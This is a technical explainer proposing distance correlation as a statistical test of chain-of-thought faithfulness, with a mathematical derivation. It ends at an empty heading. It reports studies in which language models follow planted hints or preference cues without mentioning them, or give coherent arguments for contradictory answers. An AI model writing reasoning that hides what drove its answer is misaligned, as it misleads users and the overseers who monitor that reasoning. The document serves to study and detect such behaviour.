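# Distance correlation as a test of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful

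## What faithfulness means and what the test would compare

Distance correlation measures how strongly two sets of vectors depend on each other. Over a whole population, it is zero only when the two sets are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other. Ordinary correlation can be zero even when the sets are dependent. This property makes distance correlation a candidate tool for studying the reasoning that large language models often write out before they answer, which may not match what the model computed to reach the answer. One could convert the written reasoning into one set of vectors, take a second set from inside the model, and calculate the distance correlation between them. A value near zero would suggest that the reasoning has little to do with the computation.

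### Reasoning text, activations and embeddings

Researchers call a model's step-by-step text a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a school example, finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical chain of thought states that the third side is missing, finds it with Pythagoras's theorem (25 + 144 = 169, so 13 cm) and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. A reader can check every line but can't check whether the model got to 30 by that route.

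The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token position, often thousands long, called an activation vector. A 32-layer model processing a 500-token chain of thought produces 16,000 of these vectors. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer below, and the top layer's vector determines the probabilities for the next token. The activations are therefore the closest thing to a record of the model's computation, but they are hard to interpret.

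A chain of thought is text, but distance correlation requires vectors. A text encoder, usually a separate model, converts text of any length into an embedding, a fixed-length vector that represents the text. Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together.

### What counts as faithful

The standard definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), is that an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. In that situation, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst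 outcome. They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property, because any explanation is an approximation and will be wrong somewhere.

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, so researchers use proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Distance correlation would be another proxy.

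Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. A model can reach a wrong answer by bad reasoning and report that reasoning accurately. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 chains of thought from four models. In 605 cases the answer was right and the reasoning faithful, and in 204 cases neither held. But 185 right answers came with unfaithful reasoning and 189 wrong answers with faithful reasoning, so nearly a third of the cases had one property without the other. These labels deserve some caution because the experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as skipped steps, which is close to the human judgement that Jacovi and Goldberg rule out.

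### Evidence from planted hints

A more controlled way to catch unfaithful reasoning is to plant a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong option. The hint might be a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that option, or a fake answer key that listed it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the model's chain of thought acknowledged that its answer relied on the hint.

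The text hints swayed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought for 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. For the other 3,115, the model gave reasons but left out the hint, which, as far as the experiment can show, had changed its answer. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the hints, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for one claiming that the model had picked the same option in an earlier conversation. The exact figures depend a good deal on the classifier. A second classifier, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 82.6%, which would still leave about 1,800 answers where the hint went unacknowledged.

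More recent models show the same thing to varying degrees. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave simple hints to eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model followed the hint without acknowledging it more often than it chose the same option with no hint present. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points.

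Faithfulness also depends on where a cue appears. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's preferences, such as political leaning. Among answers that followed the cue, the chain of thought less often mentioned the decision to follow it when the cue came from a tool, such as in retrieved emails, than when it was in the user's message. The gap appeared in every model and ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1.

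Models can also reason unfaithfully without a planted cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately, and the models sometimes gave a coherent-looking argument for Yes both times. Rates of unfaithful reasoning reached 13% in production models, though the rate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking was 0.04%.

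### Leaving something out

Researchers disagree about what the hint experiments measure. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these experiments count incompleteness as unfaithfulness. A language model spreads its computation over many components at once, and a chain of thought has to compress that computation into a sequence of sentences, so some detail is lost. The chain of thought may omit the hint and still accurately describe the part of the computation it covers.

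To support this, Zaman and Srivastava applied other tests to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. One test makes the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at least half of the chains of thought they could evaluate this way contained a step that mattered to the answer. They also drew 128 samples per question, because if the omission is only a matter of selection, some samples should mention the hint. For gemma-3-4b-it with the professor's hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples was close to 0.9. More samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or when black squares marked an option.

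So the argument looks good for some hints and weak for others, and a user normally reads one chain of thought, not sixteen. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains dangerous. Part of the disagreement is about what "faithful" means. They say a faithful explanation doesn't have to state every internal computation but must disclose all the critical causal factors, and a hint that flips the answer is surely one of those.

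Distinguishing completeness (how much of what mattered the text discloses) from faithfulness is still useful, because hint tests and measures of dependence treat omissions differently. A chain of thought that never mentions the professor can still vary with the computation that the professor's hint set off. Zaman and Srivastava report that such chains of thought do carry part of the hint's influence to the answer. A hint test would fail such a text, while distance correlation might well detect a dependence.

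### One number for a whole dataset

To run the proposed test, an analyst has the model write a chain of thought and an answer for each of $n$ questions, say 500. A text encoder converts the chain of thought for question $i$ into an embedding $x_i$ with $p$ numbers. The analyst also saves one activation vector $y_i$ with $q$ numbers from the model's run on the same question. This gives two tables with 500 rows each, where row $i$ in both tables belongs to question $i$. The number of columns, $p$ and $q$, can differ. Roughly, distance correlation compares the distances between questions in one table with the distances between the same questions in the other, and summarizes the comparison as a single number.

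The layout is common. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), for example, compares embedding models by using another similarity measure to compute one number from two tables over the same $n$ inputs.

That number describes the dataset as a whole. If the model wrote faithful chains of thought for 450 questions and unfaithful ones for 50, the value would not show which 50 were unfaithful, and with a single question there is nothing to correlate. Shen and colleagues complain that most research on faithfulness gives evidence about a population of explanations, when users want to know about the one they are reading. Distance correlation has the same limitation, so at best researchers could use it to compare models, kinds of question or training methods.

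The analyst also has to make several choices, such as which layer to use, and each one changes what the distance correlation describes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the set-up closest to this test. It compares a model's activations when it answers directly with its activations when it answers after a chain of thought. The causal importance of what the two sets of activations share varied a great deal with depth and generally peaked in the middle-to-late layers, before the last one.

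The analyst also has to choose between using the vector at one token position and pooling, which merges the vectors from many positions into one, usually by averaging. Wang and colleagues use only the answer position. They consider an aggregate over the whole chain of thought noisy, and they expect the relevant information to have collected at the answer position by the time the model commits to an answer.

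Timing probably matters most, because activations from before, during and after the text stand in different relations to it:

- Before the text, the activations can contain the answer already. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained simple classifiers on activations at the last token before the chain of thought. On most tasks these predicted the model's final answer with an AUC above 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
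- During the text, the analyst can follow the computation as it develops. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* decodes the model's expected final answer from its activations throughout the reasoning and compares it with what the text has stated so far. Mismatches are frequent, especially early on.
- After the text, the model has processed its own chain of thought, so the text is itself an input to the activations. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) takes its activations there, at the final position after question and reasoning, and does so at every layer.

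The analyst must also choose a text encoder. Commercial encoders apply their own pooling and normalisation, as *Ventriloquist LLMs* notes, so two of them can give different distances between the same 500 texts. Some encoders accept no more than 512 tokens, whereas the median length of the reasoning in Young's experiment ranged from 827 tokens for one model to 3,818 for another. With those encoders, the analyst would have to cut the text or embed it in pieces.

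With 32 layers, three moments and three encoders, there are already 288 versions of the test. Anyone who tried them all and reported only the lowest value could easily make a model look unfaithful, so researchers need to fix these choices in advance or correct for the number of versions they tried.

### The argument for the test

No published study appears to have run this test as of December 2026. Related studies use either a different statistic or different data. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) uses the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), another measure that can detect non-linear dependence, but applies it to a model's internal representations of its input and output to detect hallucinations. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) is closer to this test, but it computes HSIC between each token's activation vector and an embedding of the correct answer,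 not the text the model wrote. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares activations with the reasoning text, but uses classifiers. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (2025) uses distance correlation, but to relate patterns of performance on a benchmark.

There is thus no published value to hold up as typical of a faithful model or an unfaithful one, and the case for the test has to rest on an argument. Written out, with a premise that is easy to leave unstated, it goes like this:

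1. A faithful chain of thought depends on the computation that produced the answer. If the computation had gone differently, the text would have differed too.
2. The embedding preserves the relevant content of the text, and the activation vector preserves the relevant part of the computation.
3. Distance correlation is zero, in the whole population, only if embeddings and activation vectors are independent.
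4. Therefore a value near zero shows that the reasoning is unfaithful.
5. Therefore a high value shows that the reasoning is faithful.

If a faithful text must depend on the model's computation, then a text independent of that computation is unfaithful. Inferring unfaithfulness from a near-zero distance correlation follows this logic, but it also assumes that a small sample value indicates independence in the population and that independent vectors indicate an unfaithful text. Inferring faithfulness from a high value is weaker because it reverses the conditional, and an unfaithful text may also depend on the computation.

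Many older tests assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg found that this assumption, too, is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it.

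## How distance correlation is calculated and why zero means independence

Inferring unfaithful reasoning from a near-zero distance correlation relies on the theorem that a population value of zero implies independence. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced the statistic and proved the theorem. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand on a small example, and the proof is short with the right definition.

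### The calculation

The starting point is the two tables of embeddings $x_i$ and activation vectors $y_i$, with one row per question.

1. Measure the straight-line distance between every two questions, separately in each table: $a_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$ and $b_{ij} = \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert$. With 500 questions, each table gives a 500 × 500 matrix that covers 124,750 different pairs.
2. Centre each matrix twice. From every entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole matrix: $A_{ij} = a_{ij} - \bar a_{i\cdot} - \bar a_{\cdot j} + \bar a_{\cdot\cdot}$. Doing the same to $b$ gives $B$. Every row and column of $A$ and $B$ now sums to zero.
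3. Multiply the two centred matrices entry by entry and average the products. This average is the squared distance covariance:

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} A_{ij}B_{ij}$$

4. Repeat step 3 with each matrix paired with itself, which gives the two squared distance variances, and use them to put the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{dCor}^2(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,X)\;\mathrm{dCov}^2(Y,Y)}}$$

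If all the rows in one table are identical, the denominator is zero and dCor² is 0 by definition.

The method measures distances only between questions within the same table, so the two tables can have different numbers of columns. It never measures a distance between an embedding and an activation vector, which would be meaningless.

Double centring adjusts for how far each text is from the others overall. Suppose the model wrote one of its 500 chains of thought in Finnish and the rest in English. The Finnish text would probably be far from all the others, so its whole row of distances would be large. Subtracting the row and column means removes this effect. Each centred distance then shows whether questions $i$ and $j$ are closer together or further apart than expected, given how far each is from everything else.

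Double centring is necessary because the covariance of the raw distances can be zero even when the variables are dependent. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2024), in *Distance Covariance, Independence, and Pairwise Differences*, give an example with four equally likely points $(X, Y)$: (−1, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0.6) and (0, −1). The variables are dependent because $Y$ is always 1 when $X$ is −1 or 1 and never 1 when $X$ is 0, yet the covariance of the raw distances is exactly zero. After double centring, the squared distance covariance is 0.1, which gives a dCor² of about 0.26.

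### An example by hand

Let $X$ take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let $Y = X^2$. Then $X$ determines $Y$ exactly, but their ordinary correlation is 0 because $Y$ falls as $X$ goes from −1 to 0 and rises by the same amount as $X$ goes from 0 to 1.

With the values in the order −1, 0, 1, the distance matrices are

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2\\ 1 & 0 & 1\\ 2 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

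In $b$, the first and third values are at distance 0 because squaring sends both −1 and 1 to 1. To centre the top right entry of $a$, which is 2, subtract the row mean of 1 and the column mean of 1 and add the overall mean of 8/9. The result is 8/9. Doing this everywhere gives

$$A = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} -10 & 2 & 8\\ 2 & -4 & 2\\ 8 & 2 & -10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 4 & -2\\ 4 & -8 & 4\\ -2 & 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

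The nine products add up to 72/81, so their average is 8/81. The same procedure gives squared distance variances of 40/81 for $X$ and 16/81 for $Y$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{dCor}^2 = \frac{8}{\sqrt{40 \times 16}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.316,$$

and its square root, the unsquared distance correlation, is about 0.562. These three values make up the whole distribution, so 0.316 is the population value and not an estimate.

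This advantage also appears in real data. In *A Basic Treatment of the Distance Covariance*, Edelmann, Terzer and Richards (2022) tested three pairs of genes for dependence, using gene activity measurements from 295 breast cancer samples. They compared each observed statistic with 100,000 values from shuffled data. Ordinary covariance gave p-values of 0.079, 0.503 and 0.930, none of which is significant at the usual 5% threshold. Distance covariance gave p-values of at most 0.0003 for all three pairs. They chose these pairs as illustrations, so the result shows that such cases exist in real data but not how common they are.

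### Why zero means independence

Two variables are independent when their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions. Suppose half of a model's chains of thought mention a planted hint, half of its answers follow the hint, and both happen in 40% of cases. If the two were independent, both would happen in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases, so the gap between the actual probability and the product is 0.15. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw show that for yes/no variables, the squared distance covariance is the sum of the squared gaps for all four yes/no combinations. Each gap here is 0.15 in size, so the sum is 4 × 0.0225 = 0.09. The sum is zero only if all four gaps are zero, which means the variables are independent.

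Vectors of real numbers have no finite list of combinations to check, so Székely and colleagues compare characteristic functions instead. The characteristic function of a random vector $X$ is

$$\varphi_X(s) = \mathrm{E}\left[e^{i\langle s, X\rangle}\right],$$

where $\langle s, X\rangle$ is the dot product and $s$ is any vector of the same length as $X$. In effect, $s$ picks a direction and a frequency, and $\varphi_X(s)$ is the average height of a wave with that direction and frequency over the distribution of $X$. (The complex exponential keeps track of a cosine wave and a sine wave at once.) Two different distributions always differ in this average for some $s$, so the function contains everything there is to know about the distribution. In particular, $X$ and $Y$ are independent exactly when the joint characteristic function $\varphi_{X,Y}(s,t)$ equals the product $\varphi_X(s)\varphi_Y(t)$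 for every $s$ and $t$.

The population version of the squared distance covariance adds up the squared gaps between the two:

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y) = \frac{1}{c_p c_q}\iint \frac{\left|\varphi_{X,Y}(s,t) - \varphi_X(s)\varphi_Y(t)\right|^2}{\lVert s\rVert^{p+1}\,\lVert t\rVert^{q+1}}\; ds\, dt$$

Here $c_p$ and $c_q$ are constants that depend only on the numbers of columns $p$ and $q$. Dividing by the denominator gives low frequencies more weight than high ones, but every frequency gets positive weight.

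Edelmann and colleagues prove the theorem as follows. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the gap is zero everywhere, so the integral is zero. If they are dependent, the gap is non-zero at some point $(s,t)$. Characteristic functions are continuous, so the gap is also non-zero throughout a small region around that point. The weight is positive there, so the region adds a positive amount to the integral. The integrand is never negative, so no other region can cancel that amount, and the integral is greater than zero. Ordinary covariance can be zero even when $X$ and $Y$ are dependent, because its positive and negative terms can cancel.

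For the example with $Y = X^2$, a little algebra reduces the gap to

$$\varphi_{X,Y}(s,t) - \varphi_X(s)\varphi_Y(t) = \tfrac{2}{9}\,(1-\cos s)\,(1-e^{it}).$$

This is zero only when $s$ or $t$ is a multiple of $2\pi$. Putting it into the integral gives 8/81, the same result as the matrix calculation.

The two calculations agree because of an identity about waves. In one dimension,

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1-\cos(tz)}{t^2}\,dt = \pi\,|z|,$$

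and a similar formula holds for vectors of any length. With the chosen weight, every wave term in the integral therefore turns into a distance, and nobody ever has to compute a characteristic function. For samples, Székely and colleagues prove that the matrix recipe equals the integral exactly.

Other positive weights would also give zero only under independence, but many of them make the coefficient depend on the units of measurement. Székely and Rizzo (2009), in *Brownian distance covariance*, consider weights whose total over all frequencies is finite. With these weights, shrinking both variables by the same factor moves the normalised coefficient towards the square of the ordinary correlation. For $Y = X^2$ that limit is 0, so recording both variables in kilometres instead of millimetres could bring the coefficient close to 0 despite the strong dependence. The weight in the formula above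 has an infinite total, and the resulting coefficient does not change with the units.

### The conditions

The theorem requires finite first moments, meaning that the average lengths of the vectors $X$ and $Y$ are finite. Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Cauchy distribution, violate this condition, but embeddings and activations meet it because computer number formats have a largest value.

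Estimating the population value from a sample also requires the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ to be independent draws from the same joint distribution. This means that the pair for one question carries no information about the pair for another. Within a pair, $x_i$ and $y_i$ may still be dependent, and that dependence is what the test is meant to detect. Under these conditions, the sample value converges to the population value as $n$ grows. In small samples it tends to be too high, and Székely and Rizzo (2009), in *Rejoinder*, acknowledge that this bias can grow with dimension.

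The assumption that the pairs are independent is easy to violate. A benchmark may contain ten rewordings of the same problem, or the analyst may draw twenty chains of thought for each question and enter each as a separate row. An analyst who wants a value for a single chain of thought might also use its 500 token positions as rows, but neighbouring positions share most of their context, so the rows would form a time series rather than independent draws. *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation and its Applications* (Edelmann, Fokianos and Pitsillou, 2017) notes that practical data often violate the assumption and describes versions of the statistic built for time series. With the standard version, the safe design is one row per question and no near-duplicate questions.

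### How small is "near zero"?

A familiar case helps to calibrate the scale. If $X$ and $Y$ are single numbers with a joint normal distribution and ordinary correlation $r$, Székely and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{dCor}^2 = \frac{r\arcsin r + \sqrt{1-r^2} - r\arcsin\frac{r}{2} - \sqrt{4-r^2} + 1}{1 + \pi/3 - \sqrt{3}}.$$

The unsquared value is never larger than $|r|$. For small $r$ it is about 0.89 times $|r|$, so dCor² is about $0.79\,r^2$. The formula gives these values:

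| Ordinary correlation $r$ | $r^2$ | dCor² | Unsquared dCor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.089 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.206 | 0.454 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.754 | 0.868 |

People confuse the squared and unsquared values in the last two columns. If someone reports "a distance correlation of 0.1" between normal variables, the ordinary correlation is about 0.11 if that number is unsquared and about 0.35 if it is squared. One variable accounts for roughly 1% of the other's variance in the first case and about 12% in the second. Most people would call only the first negligible.

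Székely and colleagues define distance correlation as the square root, but Raymaekers and Rousseeuw omit the root and still call the result dCor. In R, the function dcor2d in the *energy* package returns the squared value, while dcor in the *dccpp* package returns the root. A threshold for "near zero" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to the squared value or the root.

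The normal case is a guide only when each variable is a single number, because the same kind of dependence can give a very different distance correlation for vectors with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

### The link to kernel methods

Some of the studies closest to the proposed test use the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which is calculated like distance covariance but with similarities in place of distances. The similarities come from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. For each table, one fills a matrix with the similarities between all pairs of rows. One then double-centres both matrices and averages the products of their matching entries, up to a constant factor.

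Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that the resemblance is exact. Distance covariance is HSIC with the kernel

$$k(x,x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x\rVert + \lVert x'\rVert - \lVert x-x'\rVert\right),$$

and the squared distance covariance is four times the HSIC. The factor of four is easy to trace. The first two terms in the bracket each depend on only one of the two points, so double centring removes them. What remains is −½ times the centred distance. HSIC multiplies two such matrices, and −½ × −½ = ¼. In the worked example, the centred kernel matrix for $X$ is exactly $-\tfrac{1}{2}A$.

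This also connects distance correlation to centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure of how similar two neural networks' internal representations are. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define it as

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}},$$

where $K$ and $L$ are the two kernel matrices. The factor of four cancels, so dCor² is simply CKA with the distance kernel. Researchers already treat the two as alternatives for the same job. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), for example, presents them side by side as measures of similarity between representations.

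But the theorem's guarantee of independence usually doesn't extend to a CKA near zero in a published paper. Kornblith and colleagues found that Gaussian and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, so they used the linear kernel, which is just the dot product, by default. With that kernel, HSIC measures only the ordinary covariances between the columns of the two tables. For $Y = X^2$, linear CKA is exactly 0, while dCor² is 0.316. Squaring the distances in step 1 of the distance calculation causes the same failure, because double-centred squared distances are dot products up to a factor of −2. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) uses this link to relate linear kernels to matrices of squared distances. Székely and colleagues show that the independence theorem still holds if the distances are raised to any power strictly between 0 and 2, but at 2 the statistic for single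 numbers equals $|r|$.

The Gaussian kernel keeps the independence property, but it requires a choice of bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a small bandwidth emphasises agreement among close neighbours. Two analysts who choose different bandwidths can therefore get different values from the same data. Standard distance correlation has no bandwidth, which is a practical advantage in a test where the analyst must already choose the layer, the token position and the text encoder. It may be less sensitive, since Sejdinovic and colleagues found that other kernels from the same family can detect some dependences better.

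### What a value of 1 means

Székely and colleagues prove that if the sample dCor² reaches its maximum of 1, one can turn one table into the other by shifting it, rotating or reflecting it, and multiplying everything by a single number. Every distance between two questions in the activation table is then a fixed multiple of the distance between the same questions in the embedding table.

This is much stricter than requiring each table to determine the other. If $X$ is the four corners of a square and $Y$ is the same corners after the square is stretched tenfold along one side, each corner of the square determines the corresponding corner of the rectangle, and the reverse, but dCor² is only 0.73. It was 0.316 for $Y = X^2$, where $X$ determines $Y$ but not the reverse.

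Stretching matters for activations because they vary far more in some directions than in others. Kornblith and colleagues point out that Euclidean distances between examples depend mainly on the directions of greatest variance. If the part of an activation vector that determines the answer varies only a little, it contributes little to the distances, and a text that tracked it perfectly could still have a low distance correlation with the activations.

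Rescaling all directions to the same variance first, as in a version that Székely and colleagues describe, isn't a usable way to remove the effect here. With 500 questions and 4,000 columns, the covariance matrix that the rescaling needs has no inverse. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations, including stretching, gives any two tables the same score against a third if each has at least as many columns as rows and its rows are linearly independent.

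Values between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret than 0 or 1. Böttcher (2020), in *Notes on the interpretation of dependence measures*, argues that variables are either dependent or independent, and that "strength of dependence" has no general definition. Distance correlation also changes with the separate distributions of $X$ and $Y$, even when the relation between them stays the same. For example, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw calculate the case where $Y = X^2$ again but $X$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and get a dCor² of about 0.24 instead of 0.316.

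If one model scores 0.24 and another 0.32, the second model's text doesn't necessarily depend more on its activations, because the models may spread their activations differently. Böttcher recommends comparing p-values when the variables are vectors. But a p-value measures the evidence that some dependence exists, so it shrinks as the number of questions grows even if the dependence stays the same.

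## Why small samples inflate the estimate, and how to correct it

The population value of dCor² is zero for independent vectors, but the value an analyst calculates from 500 questions usually isn't. The plug-in estimate, which comes from double centring, multiplying and averaging, is too high when the sample is small or the vectors have many dimensions. For 500 pairs of unrelated vectors it can be 0.3 or even 0.97, and an analyst who took 0.97 at face value would think the text followed the computation almost perfectly.

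### The zeros on the diagonal

Cope (2009), in *Discussion of: Brownian distance covariance*, traced the inflation to the diagonals of the distance matrices. Every item is at distance zero from itself, so the diagonal entries are all zero, while the other entries are mostly well above zero. Double centring doesn't remove this contrast. Because the diagonal is in the same place in both matrices, they look similar even when the underlying variables are unrelated. Cope, who worked on genomic data with small samples and high dimensions, noted that the resulting bias grows with the dimension of the data and vanishes as the sample grows.

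The size of the bias under independence takes only a few lines to work out. Let $\mu_1$ be the mean distance between the embeddings of two random questions, and $\mu_2$ the mean distance between their activation vectors. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension*, give the expected entries of the centred matrix $A$: $\mu_1/n$ off the diagonal and $\mu_1/n - \mu_1$ on it. With 500 questions and $\mu_1 = 1$, these are 0.002 and −0.998. If the tables are independent, the expected product of two matching entries is the product of their expectations. The $n$ diagonal entries then contribute $n \cdot \frac{(n-1)^2}{n^2}\mu_1\mu_2$ to the sum, and the $n(n-1)$ others contribute $n(n-1) \cdot \frac{1}{n^2}\mu_1\mu_2$. Adding the two and dividing by $n^2$ gives

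$$\mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{dCov}^2_n\right] = \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,\mu_1\mu_2 .$$

With 500 questions, the diagonal holds 0.2% of the entries and produces 99.8% of this bias.

For dependent data the expectation has more terms. Edelmann, Fokianos and Pitsillou give it as

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{dCov}^2_n\right] = \frac{n-1}{n^3}\Big[(n-2)^2\,\mathrm{dCov}^2 + 2(n-1)\,\gamma - (n-2)\,\mu_1\mu_2\Big],$$

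where $\gamma$ is the mean product of the two distances for a random pair of questions. Under independence $\gamma = \mu_1\mu_2$ and the population dCov² is zero, which brings back the shorter formula. (The general formula in Székely and Rizzo's 2009 *Rejoinder* is correct only under independence.)

The bias can depend greatly on how the variables are related. In the earlier example with $Y = X^2$, the formula gives an expected dCov² of 0.100 for ten observations, against a population value of 0.099, so there is almost no bias. If $X$ and $Y$ had the same marginal distributions but were independent, the expected value would be 0.036, against a population value of 0.

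### Why the estimate tends to 1

The effect of a $0.002\,\mu_1\mu_2$ bias on dCor² depends on its size relative to the real variation in distances, because dCor² divides by the distance variances. In high dimensions that variation is relatively small, so even this small bias can matter.

The squared distance between two vectors is a sum with one term per column. If the columns are independent and similarly distributed, the sum grows in proportion to the number of columns $p$, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt p$. The relative differences between distances therefore shrink like $1/\sqrt p$, and when $p$ is large, every text is about equally far from every other text.

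Suppose all the distances in the first table equal $\mu_1$ exactly. The distance matrix is then $\mu_1(J - I)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is the matrix of ones, and double centring turns it into

$$A = -\mu_1\left(I - \tfrac{1}{n}J\right).$$

The same steps give $B = -\mu_2\left(I - \tfrac{1}{n}J\right)$. The two centred matrices are multiples of the same matrix, so dCor² is exactly 1, and shuffling the activation vectors among the questions doesn't change it.

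Székely and Rizzo prove that the plug-in estimate approaches 1 for independent vectors with independent, identically distributed columns when $n$ stays fixed and the numbers of columns grow. In their simulation with 30 pairs of random vectors, the unsquared estimate rose from 0.43 with one column to above 0.99 with 256.

### A floor for normal vectors

Real embeddings and activations are somewhere between one column and the limit. The number of columns is a poor guide to where, because a few directions may carry most of the variance. A better guide is the effective dimension,

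$$r = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and tr, the trace, is the sum of its diagonal entries. If all $p$ directions have the same variance, $r = p$. If ten directions out of 4,096 have variance 100 and the rest have variance 1, $r$ is only about 249.

We can approximate the plug-in estimate for independent normal vectors if we assume that both tables have the same effective dimension $r$, and that $r$ is large enough for the distances to vary little around their mean.

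1. The squared mean distance is $\mu^2 \approx 2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$.
2. To first order, a distance differs from its mean by a term for each of the two vectors and a term for their dot product. Double centring removes the separate terms. The dot product term remains, and its mean square gives a population squared distance variance of $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)/(2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)$.
3. Dividing the first result by the second gives $4r$, so the squared distance variance is about $\mu^2/(4r)$.
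4. In the sample, the diagonal adds about $\mu_1\mu_2/n$ to the distance covariance and $\mu^2/n$ to each distance variance.

For independent vectors, the numerator contains only the bias, and the ratio is

$$\mathrm{dCor}^2_n \approx \frac{\mu^2/n}{\mu^2/(4r) + \mu^2/n} = \frac{4r}{n+4r}.$$

This is the floor, the value to expect when there is no dependence at all:

| Effective dimension $r$ | Floor with 500 questions | Floor with 5,000 questions | Questions needed for a floor of 0.01 |
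|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.008 | 3,960 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 19,800 |
| 200 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 79,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 396,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.77 | about 1.6 million |

The last column is $396r$. These values are calculated for the model case, not measured on a language model, whose activations may not be normally distributed. If the two tables have different effective dimensions, the floor is the geometric mean of their separate floors. With 500 questions, an embedding table with $r = 50$ and an activation table with $r = 200$ would give a floor of about 0.42.

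The floor also compresses real differences. Under the same approximations, a true value of $c$ appears as $c + (1-c) \times \text{floor}$. With 500 questions and $r = 50$, a true 0 appears as 0.29 and a true 0.2 as 0.43. And because the floor rises with $r$, an analyst who compares layers by their plug-in values may simply be ranking them by effective dimension. (Population values can themselves shrink as dimension grows, which is a separate effect.)

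### The corrected estimate

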